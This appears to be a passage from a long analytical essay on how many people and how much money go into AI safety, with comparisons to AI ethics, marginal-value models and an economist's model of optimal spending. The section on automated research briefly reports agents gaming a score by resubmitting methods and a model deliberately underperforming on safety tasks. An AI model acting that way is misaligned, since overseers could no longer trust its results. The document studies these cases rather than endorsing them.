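But the two totals don't cover quite the same people. The 2025 list includes organizations that the 2022 count missed, so some of the growth comes from better searching. The 2022 count, though, included a category of about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees that the 2025 list lacks. One reader estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, safety researchers were a shrinking share of all AI researchers even though their number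 was growing.

### What readers found wrong with it

The figures for the big companies surprised several readers. McAleese gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety researchers and OpenAI only 15. He said he looked at the companies' research agendas and counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He acknowledged that this method could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time.

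University researchers are easy to miss too. A reader at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, while McAleese had put it at 10. The same reader pointed out that many academics, including groups in China, do safety research without calling it that.

Other errors make the count too high. McAleese at first listed Apart Research twice. He also counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where one staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. His table includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, though both are better known for work on present harms. The usual figure for AI safety therefore already includes part of the AI ethics field.

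Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his numbers for past years upward, and suggested that he might still be undercounting the field by 50% to 100%. If he keeps finding people who had been working on safety for years, the reader reasoned, there must be others he hasn't found yet. This is not very strong evidence, because his new assumption about constant size would have raised the old figures even if he had found nobody new. The gaps at companies and universities are a better reason to believe in an undercount of that size.

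### Inside the companies

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4%, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That count is much larger than the 105 McAleese had found at the same companies, including their governance staff.

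OpenAI accounts for most of the difference. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that he included people who build guardrails, test models, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate problems. McAleese's 15 do technical safety research. Both numbers could be fair, since an engineer who stops ChatGPT from explaining how to make a weapon works on safety but may never study how to control a superintelligence.

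The percentage also depends on who else works at the company. Hiring salespeople, for example, lowers it without reducing the amount of safety research. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Evans (2026). Two hundred people are 4.4% of the first number and 2.5% of the second. OpenAI was hiring in every department, so most of the new employees need not be capabilities researchers.

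Even OpenAI's safety teams are hard to track. In July 2026 the company merged safety with research as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, one of the groups Kolter had named. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). A merger might spread safety work through the company or shrink it, and an outsider counting team pages couldn't tell which.

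### From six hundred to several thousand

Government staff are also hard to count. McAleese counts 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute (including governance staff), 50 at the European AI Office, and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, twice his figure for technical staff there. The European office has over 125 employees, but many of them promote the use of AI or work on rules that have little to do with catastrophic risks.

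80,000 Hours now thinks McAleese's total is too low, partly because he looked for organizations that call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. This estimate also uses a wider definition, which includes the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power and questions about the welfare of AI systems.

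| Who counts | People |
|---|---|
| Technical FTEs at AI safety organizations, 2025 | about 600 |
| Adding policy, governance and advocacy | about 1,100 |
| Replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's | about 1,370 |
| Assuming McAleese missed 50% to 100% of the field | 1,650 to 2,200 |
| Everyone focused on the most important risks from advanced AI | a few thousand |

Most of the range therefore comes from decisions about whom to include. Two people who estimate that 600 and 3,000 people work on AI safety may agree on the facts. Either number is small for a global problem. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, according to 80,000 Hours.

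Nobody appears to have published a full count of AI safety researchers for 2026, and including trainees would make a count harder. Fellowships in technical AI safety expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. If each fellow worked full-time for three months, their work would amount to 500 to 625 full-time equivalents, roughly what McAleese found in the whole technical field in 2025. But many fellows are beginners who need supervision, and some won't stay in the field.

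### Papers

Counting publications avoids the problem with team pages and allows a direct comparison with AI ethics. Of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller searched, 3.4% dealt with safety and 3.5% with ethics, with papers on both counted in each figure. About 94% dealt with neither.

Those 94% include pure theory and applications of existing methods to medicine or weather, as well as capabilities research. Roytburg and Miller also defined safety so broadly that their figure for its share is generous. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which searched a much larger body of literature from 2017 to 2022, put safety at about 2% of AI research.

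Company publications are less reliable evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked at 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. It used a language model to classify each item by its title as safety research or not. OpenAI's share of safety work had been rising, DeepMind's had risen slightly, and Anthropic's had clearly fallen.

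Anthropic had more products to announce by 2025, and each announcement lowers safety's share, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that its researchers care less about safety. A blog post about a new coding tool also counts as much as a safety project that took a year. Comparing the three companies is less reliable than following one over time, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose what goes on their front pages, while DeepMind's index covers ordinary research papers.

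### One safety researcher for how many others?

A rough ratio of safety researchers to AI researchers requires an estimate of the total number of AI researchers, which two surveys described earlier provide. Grace and colleagues contacted about 20,000 AI researchers, and O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a broader group of 99,516 authors.

For the low case, take McAleese's 600 technical FTEs and the larger group of authors:

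600 ÷ 99,516 = 0.6%, or one safety researcher for every 166 AI authors

For the high case, suppose that McAleese missed half of the technical field, so that the true number is 1,200, and use the smaller group:

1,200 ÷ 20,000 = 6%, or one for every 17

The low and high cases differ by a factor of ten, which reflects how little anyone knows. The low case is almost certainly too low, because it divides the number of full-time safety workers by everyone who helped write an AI paper, including students and occasional users. The high case may be too high, because it leaves out thousands of company engineers who build models and never publish. Olson's figure and the conference share fall in between, and both are 3.4% by coincidence. About one in thirty is a reasonable guess.

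No comparable headcount exists for AI ethics. Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than 400 of its employees worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time, which is at least as many as Kolter counted in safety at OpenAI. Much of that work is checking that products follow company rules, and some of it would count as safety. Many researchers work in both fields, so assigning each person to only one would be somewhat arbitrary.

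### Money for safety

Funding for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people working on it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, lists what each philanthropic funder gave in 2025 and what it expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
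| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half the money in both years. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The 2025 figure is lower than the one in the table because Manifund also counts a fund for catastrophic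 risks in general.

The 2026 total needs more caution because it includes commitments that may not be spent that year. Some of Coefficient Giving's largest grants will last for years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization that is unlikely to spend it all at once. A few sums also appear in two rows because some funders give to others on the list, though Manifund says this doesn't change the overall picture.

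The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list. Its program includes defenses against biological attacks and work on how AI affects young people, so some of this money could equally be counted as funding for AI ethics rather than AI safety. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pools several donors' money, had not published its first results either. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons, the 2026 total is about $1.56 billion.

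Smaller entries are uncertain as well. An earlier *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) doubled the growth in Longview's published total between the end of 2025 and June, from $89 million to $266 million, to cover the full year. That gives $354 million, but the November edition lists $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and others, gave only 86% of its 2025 grants to AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025)), so its AI funding that year was nearer $30 million.

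Governments spend far less. Britain's institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years, and Congress has given the American center around $10 million a year. The three budgets total a little over $100 million a year. Britain's fund for alignment research has grown from £15 million to over £27 million, partly with contributions from foundations and AI companies.

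No AI company publishes what it spends on safety. If Olson's 373 people cost $1 million each per year, their employers spend about $370 million a year on them. If each also uses $1 million worth of computing, the total is about $750 million. Both totals are guesses, and the computing estimate is the weakest part. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on superintelligence 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Fortune reported the following year that the team never received anything close to that.

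### Money for everything else

These figures total $2 billion to $2.7 billion for AI safety in 2026. At the start of that year, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of about $650 billion on data centers and other long-lived equipment, most of it for AI. Safety spending is therefore 0.3% to 0.4% of that amount.

This comparison makes safety look smaller than it is, because a data center mostly serves customers, and safety researchers use it too. Research budgets are a fairer comparison. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, it spent as much in just over two weeks as all the philanthropists on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in the whole year. Some of OpenAI's spending was on safety, but even if a tenth of it was, the gap would still be very large.

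AI ethics appears to receive much less from philanthropists than AI safety does. The largest recent program, Humanity AI, comes to $100 million a year, which is less than a fifth of what safety received in 2025 and about a twentieth of what it is expected to receive in 2026. Nobody publishes a list of ethics funders as thorough as Manifund's, so smaller grants are easy to miss. Ethics researchers also depend more on universities and public research councils. Britain, for example, put £31 million into Responsible AI UK in 2023.

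The two fields therefore publish about equally often at conferences, but donors give safety several times as much. This fits a researcher's complaint to Bo and colleagues that the safety groups have the money. The gap may also mean that much of the new safety money hasn't yet led to papers, since philanthropic funding more than tripled in 2026 and new organizations need time to hire people and finish their first projects.

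## What follows from the field being small

Career advisers and donors often treat the small size of AI safety as a reason to join it or fund it. The field had about 1,100 people in 2025, or perhaps twice that, so they argue that one more person can make an unusually large difference. The full argument has four premises:

1. Preventing an AI catastrophe is very important.
2. Additional work makes a catastrophe less likely.
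3. Each new person achieves less than the one before, because earlier arrivals take the most promising projects.
4. Few people do this work so far.

If all four are true, a newcomer does more good in AI safety than on an equally important problem that already occupies tens of thousands of people. Without diminishing returns, the number of people already working on a problem wouldn't matter. If every fire inspector prevented one fire a year no matter how many inspectors a city had, the hundredth would be as useful as the first.

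### What one more person adds

A common way to make this precise is to write the benefit of all the work on a problem as

benefit = k × ln(R)

where R is the resources devoted to the problem, such as the number of people, and k combines its importance with how readily it yields to effort (its tractability). The natural logarithm, ln, rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Each doubling of R adds the same benefit, about 0.69 × k, so going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The marginal value of one more person is the slope of this curve:

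marginal value = k ÷ R

Suppose two problems have the same k, and 1,100 people work on one while 11,000 work on the other. A newcomer would add k/1,100 to the first or k/11,000 to the second, and so would do ten times as much good in the smaller field.

The formula also gives the best way to divide people between problems. Suppose 10,000 people are available for two problems, and k is 3 for one and 1 for the other. Moving someone across helps as long as that person would add more on the other side, so the best division is the one where the marginal values are equal. If x people work on the problem with the higher k, that means

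3 ÷ x = 1 ÷ (10,000 − x)

which gives x = 7,500, leaving 2,500 for the other problem. An equal split would be wasteful, because at 5,000 each a person does three times as much good on the more important problem. Sending nearly everyone there would be worse. With 9,900 people on one problem and 100 on the other, the next person would do 33 times as much good on the supposedly minor one.

By this rule, each problem should get a share in proportion to its k. About one AI researcher in thirty works on safety, so that division would be ideal only if k were 29 times as high for the rest of AI research as for safety. Some people may believe this, if they expect AI to cure most diseases and think extinction very unlikely. But there is no reason to expect the actual division to match anyone's estimate of k, since companies hire the researchers who will make them money.

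Nobody has measured how fast returns diminish in AI safety, and the logarithm is mainly a convenient guess. If the benefit grew with the square root of R instead, the smaller field's advantage would shrink, and the newcomer would do only about three times as much good in the field of 1,100 as in the field of 11,000.

### Fields that are small for a reason

Hardly anyone works on perpetual-motion machines, but one more person would achieve nothing because k is zero. Smaller differences in k matter too. If one field is ten times smaller than another but its k is also ten times lower, a newcomer achieves as much in either.

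For AI safety, k depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of the researchers' 5% should value the same work about a thirteenth as much, which more than cancels a tenfold advantage from the field being smaller. The argument from neglectedness therefore can't persuade skeptics about the risk, and only gives people who already take the risk seriously a reason to think they may be especially useful.

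Poor incentives and a late start explain the field's small size better than the idea that capable people looked at the problem and decided it was hopeless. A company that makes extinction less likely can't charge the rest of the world for it, so businesses would probably invest too little even if the work went well. Until a few years ago, there were also no powerful models to experiment on.

Very small fields may have increasing rather than diminishing returns. A lone researcher has nobody to find mistakes in a proof or share the work of building tools. Ten researchers can form 45 pairs of collaborators and twenty can form 190, so doubling a tiny group can more than double what it achieves. AI safety as a whole has probably passed this stage, but some parts of it haven't, such as the study of how many AI systems might fail together. A donor who believes in increasing returns should fund one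 team of ten on that subject rather than one researcher on each of ten subjects. Under the formula k ÷ R, the donor would instead spread the money across the ten subjects.

A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compares the field with famous technical projects. The commenter lists about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and concludes that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major problem. The same list also includes the Apollo program, with 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, with one. The figures came from a chatbot, so they are rough. The genome and vaccine projects also had a clear end point, while nobody knows what a complete solution to controlling a superintelligence would look like.

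### Posts, mentors and grantmakers

The formula treats people as interchangeable, but AI safety has plenty of eager beginners and too few people who can supervise them, run organizations or decide where money should go.

Most new technical researchers enter through fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organizations in the field. Less prestigious programs may do worse. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and found that experienced researchers are scarce, so organizations look for recruits who can work with little supervision, which few beginners can do.

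A field this small runs out of mentors quickly. As a rough estimate, if about 500 fellows are in training at any time and one experienced researcher can supervise five, the programs need 100 mentors, a sixth of the technical field by McAleese's count. Mentoring leaves those researchers less time for their own work, and graduates still need supervision once they have jobs.

Applicants outnumber places elsewhere too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its alignment fund. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60. Some of the rejected projects were presumably weak, but there is no sign here of a shortage of people who want to do the work.

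The shortage of grantmakers is more surprising. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who now leads AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. If they distribute the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each will be responsible for $31 million to $62 million on average. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving says that when the organization neglects a good idea, it is probably because "we don't have enough capacity to think about it much". Foundations are trying to fix this. Longview Philanthropy, for example, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year.

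Organizations also struggle to find operations staff, who handle contracts, hiring and budgets. Hundreds of people may apply for a general post, but hardly any have both the professional experience and knowledge of the field that employers want. Without a head of operations, an organization may be unable to hire the researchers it has money for. Information security is another gap, since nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board require it and few programs teach it. However, much of this evidence comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving, and very little public information exists about what governance organizations need.

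How much a newcomer adds depends on these shortages. Suppose the best applicant for a research post would produce 10 units of useful work a year and the runner-up 9. By taking the job, the best applicant adds 1 unit, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. An experienced manager who supervises five people whom nobody else could have taken on may add most of what the five produce. The field's small size is therefore a good reason for an experienced manager or security engineer to consider moving into it. It is a weaker reason for a graduate who would be the eight-hundredth applicant, though applying takes little effort and selection is so imperfect that a rejection is weak evidence against the applicant.

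### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable, which could bring a catastrophe closer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method, and OpenAI used it to turn a program that only continued text into ChatGPT.

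frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, mentions this example but thinks such side effects are usually small, because so much talent and money already goes into capabilities research. Diminishing returns support this. Take round numbers of 1,000 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers, and suppose a new safety researcher's work also helps capabilities as much as half a capabilities researcher would. Safety research grows by 0.1%, and capabilities research by less than 0.002%.

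But averages hide the rare result that changes the whole industry, as human feedback did. Newcomers can reduce the danger by choosing work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as finding out whether a model hides its abilities from testers. An extra person also tends to matter most in such work. If a technique makes chatbots more pleasant to use, companies will probably develop it without help from a charity.

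### Whether the money has bought results

A more basic objection is that additional work may not help. Gary Marcus said in December 2025 that "you can't really align" large language models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). People tell the models not to make things up, but the models still do. He thinks alignment needs a much stronger solution. A donor who agrees might reasonably ask what the field has achieved with its money. Philanthropists gave it more than half a billion dollars in 2025, and nobody has demonstrated a way to keep control of an AI much more intelligent than people. Evan Hubinger himself says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning one.

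How much this failure should discourage the donor depends on how soon workable methods would be expected to succeed. Suppose the donor initially saw a 50% chance that present methods could ever solve the problem. If workable methods had an 80% chance of succeeding by now, the failure should lower the donor's estimate to about 17%. If they had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall to about 44%. The smaller drop seems more accurate, since most of the money is very recent and nobody has a superintelligence on which to demonstrate a solution.

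The field has also made enough progress on lesser problems to reassure some of its members. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself, however, describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

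An optimist like Garriga-Alonso gives donors as much reason to hesitate as Marcus does. Extra alignment work is worth little if the problem is nearly solved or can't be solved. It is worth most if success is possible but uncertain, as most people in the field seem to believe.

Even if Marcus is right about language models, his objection is to the kind of research more than the amount. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for any system to pursue goals, doesn't depend on language models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three active groups working on it, with eight people in total. A donor who shares Marcus's doubts should look for neglected approaches like this one, though their tractability is also uncertain.

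### The same argument for AI ethics

AI ethics is also a small field, and people who find the argument from neglectedness convincing for safety should apply it to ethics too. Humanity AI's $100 million a year compares with the $1.85 billion expected for safety in 2026. If k were equal for both fields and these were their only resources, another dollar would do about 18 times as much good in ethics as in safety.

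The true advantage must be smaller, because ethics research has other sources of money, and neither field is more neglected when measured by the number of conference papers. A donor should count everything that contributes to the work, including researchers someone else pays.

But the case for ethics doesn't require k to be equal for both fields. In the editor's invented numbers, an AI catastrophe has an expected harm of 5 units and present harms amount to 1. If both fields are equally good at reducing the harm they study, k is five times higher for safety, and ethics should get a sixth of the combined $1.95 billion. That is about $325 million, more than three times what Humanity AI provides. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.38% instead of 5%, ethics should get nearly three quarters of the money. Only someone who puts k for safety at more than 18 times k for ethics, as people who count all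 future generations often do, should want an even more lopsided division than these funding figures show.

Either field could be the more tractable one. An auditor can find this year that a hiring tool rejects qualified women, and a regulator can order the company to fix it. But where business opposition is the main obstacle, as it was to Colorado's rules on hiring, another research paper may change little.

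Whether safety and ethics compete depends on the resource. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI has to choose between them. They compete less across foundations, since a dollar that Coefficient Giving withheld from alignment research would not automatically go to a project on biased hiring and might go to malaria instead.

AI safety and AI ethics compete for technical staff mainly with capabilities research. If we add 1,000 ethics researchers to the round numbers above, moving all of them to safety would double safety research but leave no one working on AI ethics. Moving 1,000 people from capabilities instead would also double safety research, and would shrink capabilities research by about 3%. Each field therefore has far more to gain by recruiting from AI companies than from the other field. This is hard, because companies pay well and give researchers more computing power. Also, not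 every engineer can quickly learn how to interview workers about the software that manages them.

### When AI agents do the research

All these calculations count only people, but AI agents now do some of the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that agents are attractive because there are "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in very little time, and that human researchers are scarce and slow.

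The most ambitious published test is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery, social bias and privacy violations. For each behavior, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method to reduce it. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

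Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance it closed, averaged over several tests. A method scored zero unless it improved the results on every test. The agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success). They closed 60% for social bias and 57% for privacy, so automated research can serve AI ethics too. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

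Chen and colleagues then paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each had up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the AI agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. The agents' best method, however, was only 20% better than the best human one. The conditions also favored the agents, which could try again about 150 times and keep the best result, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored.

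The difference in price is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150. The $4 doesn't include the computers that trained the small models. An earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, cost $22 an hour with training included.

Five agents spent 48 hours on each of ten problems, for a total of 2,400 hours. That is slightly more than a full-time employee works in a year, and the running costs were less than $10,000. It would be silly to count the agents as 1.2 more people in the field, but leaving them out misses real work. As agents improve, the computing power available to a safety team may become a better measure of its capacity than the number of people on it. A company could then double its safety research without hiring anyone, or hold back a large team by denying it computing power.

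People still limit how much of this work is useful. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the week writing code and running experiments, and 20% choosing problems and checking results. If agents take over all the coding and experiments, the researcher can finish five times as many projects. Adding more agents won't raise that number, because choosing and checking now take up the whole week. Adding someone with good judgment becomes more valuable, and adding a beginner who mainly writes code becomes less valuable, which will make the shortage of senior staff worse.

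### What the agents can't yet judge

Chen and colleagues chose problems with good tests, so an agent could find out within an hour whether an idea had worked. Much of AI safety lacks such tests. For example, researchers have no score that measures whether a method that controls today's models will control far more capable ones.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge research of this harder kind. They had experienced researchers rate AI-written proposals for safety research, discuss their disagreements in pairs and rate the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the raters were confident that one was clearly better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the better proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points. Anthropic's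 Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Even the human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussion. A reader commented on *TASTE* that the models had no chance to discuss anything, so the fair comparison is with people who have talked a proposal over. If experienced researchers can barely agree on which of two projects is better, grantmakers will often choose the wrong one, and a donor's extra dollar will do less good than a list of good ideas would suggest.

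Models do much better at judging experiments with a measurable outcome, which are common in capabilities research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half the computing power, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. *TASTE* compares models with human opinion and *TasteVal* with measured results, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that agents may speed up capabilities research more than the hardest safety research. If agents made capabilities researchers ten times as productive and safety researchers only three times, today's ratio of one safety researcher to thirty capabilities researchers would in effect become one to a hundred. Chen and colleagues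 also worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because dangerous behavior that appears only after days of work takes far longer to test.

Large numbers of agents can also give false confidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Agents that are copies of one model share its blind spots, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for this. If n estimates have errors with a correlation of c, averaging them is only as good as averaging

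n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten independent researchers, and a million are worth no more than that.

Someone also has to read what the agents produce. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run generated a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes. Researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a lucky score. More worryingly, OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks, as frmsaul notes.

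frmsaul's remedy is a large public benchmark for safety research, which would show people which tasks they can safely hand to which model and give companies a reason to compete at it. Building one would itself take experienced researchers, because somebody has to decide what is worth measuring. A field of a thousand people with millions of agents could still be very short of people who can do that.

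## How much society should spend in total

AI safety will receive roughly $2 billion to $2.7 billion in 2026, less than 0.01% of US GDP. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of GDP a year for the next decade would be justified. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him, puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

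Jones counts only the lives of people alive today, so nobody has to care about distant generations to accept his argument. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think this is the right approach for a democracy, because an argument that counted all future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept. They believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

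### The model

Imagine a person who divides an income between consumption, c, and spending that makes extinction less likely, x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and its probability δ(x) falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, V is the satisfaction from the rest of the person's life, and β reduces V slightly because it comes later.

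At the best x, the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other. The satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less equals the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, this condition becomes

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which is consistent with a person paying $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

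For the other two numbers Jones picks values he considers low. He sets the risk at 1% and the elasticity at 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. That gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and s is also about 1.8%. In slides from July 2025, Jones used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1% instead. The product is the same, but each input had moved by a factor of ten, which suggests how loosely anyone can pin them down.

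In a simpler calculation, he values avoiding a 1% chance of death at 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year, which is the most people should pay to eliminate the risk completely.

### The calibrated version

Spending probably can't eliminate the risk, and each further dollar probably does less. Jones therefore builds a second version with a starting risk of 1%, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the other half, lowering the risk to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. If society spends a share s of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

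0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10 × s)

Jones finds that the best share is 15.8% of GDP. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
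| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations.

In 33.1% of Jones's simulations, the best share to spend on safety was zero. This happens when the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it, so that even the first dollar does more good as consumption. Either cutting the starting risk to 0.1% or making the spending a fifth as effective is enough to bring the best share to zero. The 33.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%, so it is not the probability that safety spending is pointless. When he let the risk go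 up to 10%, zero was best in only 12.8% of simulations and the average share rose to 20.7%.

### Ten years of costs

The calibrated percentages appear much too high. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, and it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The total is even more than the $100,000 that Jones says it would be worth paying to eliminate the whole risk.

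The problem is that the calculation confuses years with periods. Each period in the model lasts ten years, so spending a tenth of a period's income means giving up a full year's income. But Jones values a life at 180 periods of consumption, when it is worth 180 years, or 18 periods. This makes the benefits look ten times larger, relative to the costs, than they are.

With the costs counted in full, the same equations give a best share of 15.8% of GDP only if the starting risk is 10%, and 8.3% only if it is 5%. At Jones's own starting risk of 1%, the best share is zero. Spending a full year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars spent return slightly more, but still only about 40 cents each. Spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. By a rough recalculation,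 zero would be best in more than three quarters of the main simulations, rather than a third.

The simpler 1.8% figure also shrinks when spread over time. The total is 1.8% of one year's income, or about 0.18% a year for ten years. For the United States that is roughly $56 billion a year, still more than twenty times what AI safety will receive in 2026.

### What a billion dollars has to achieve

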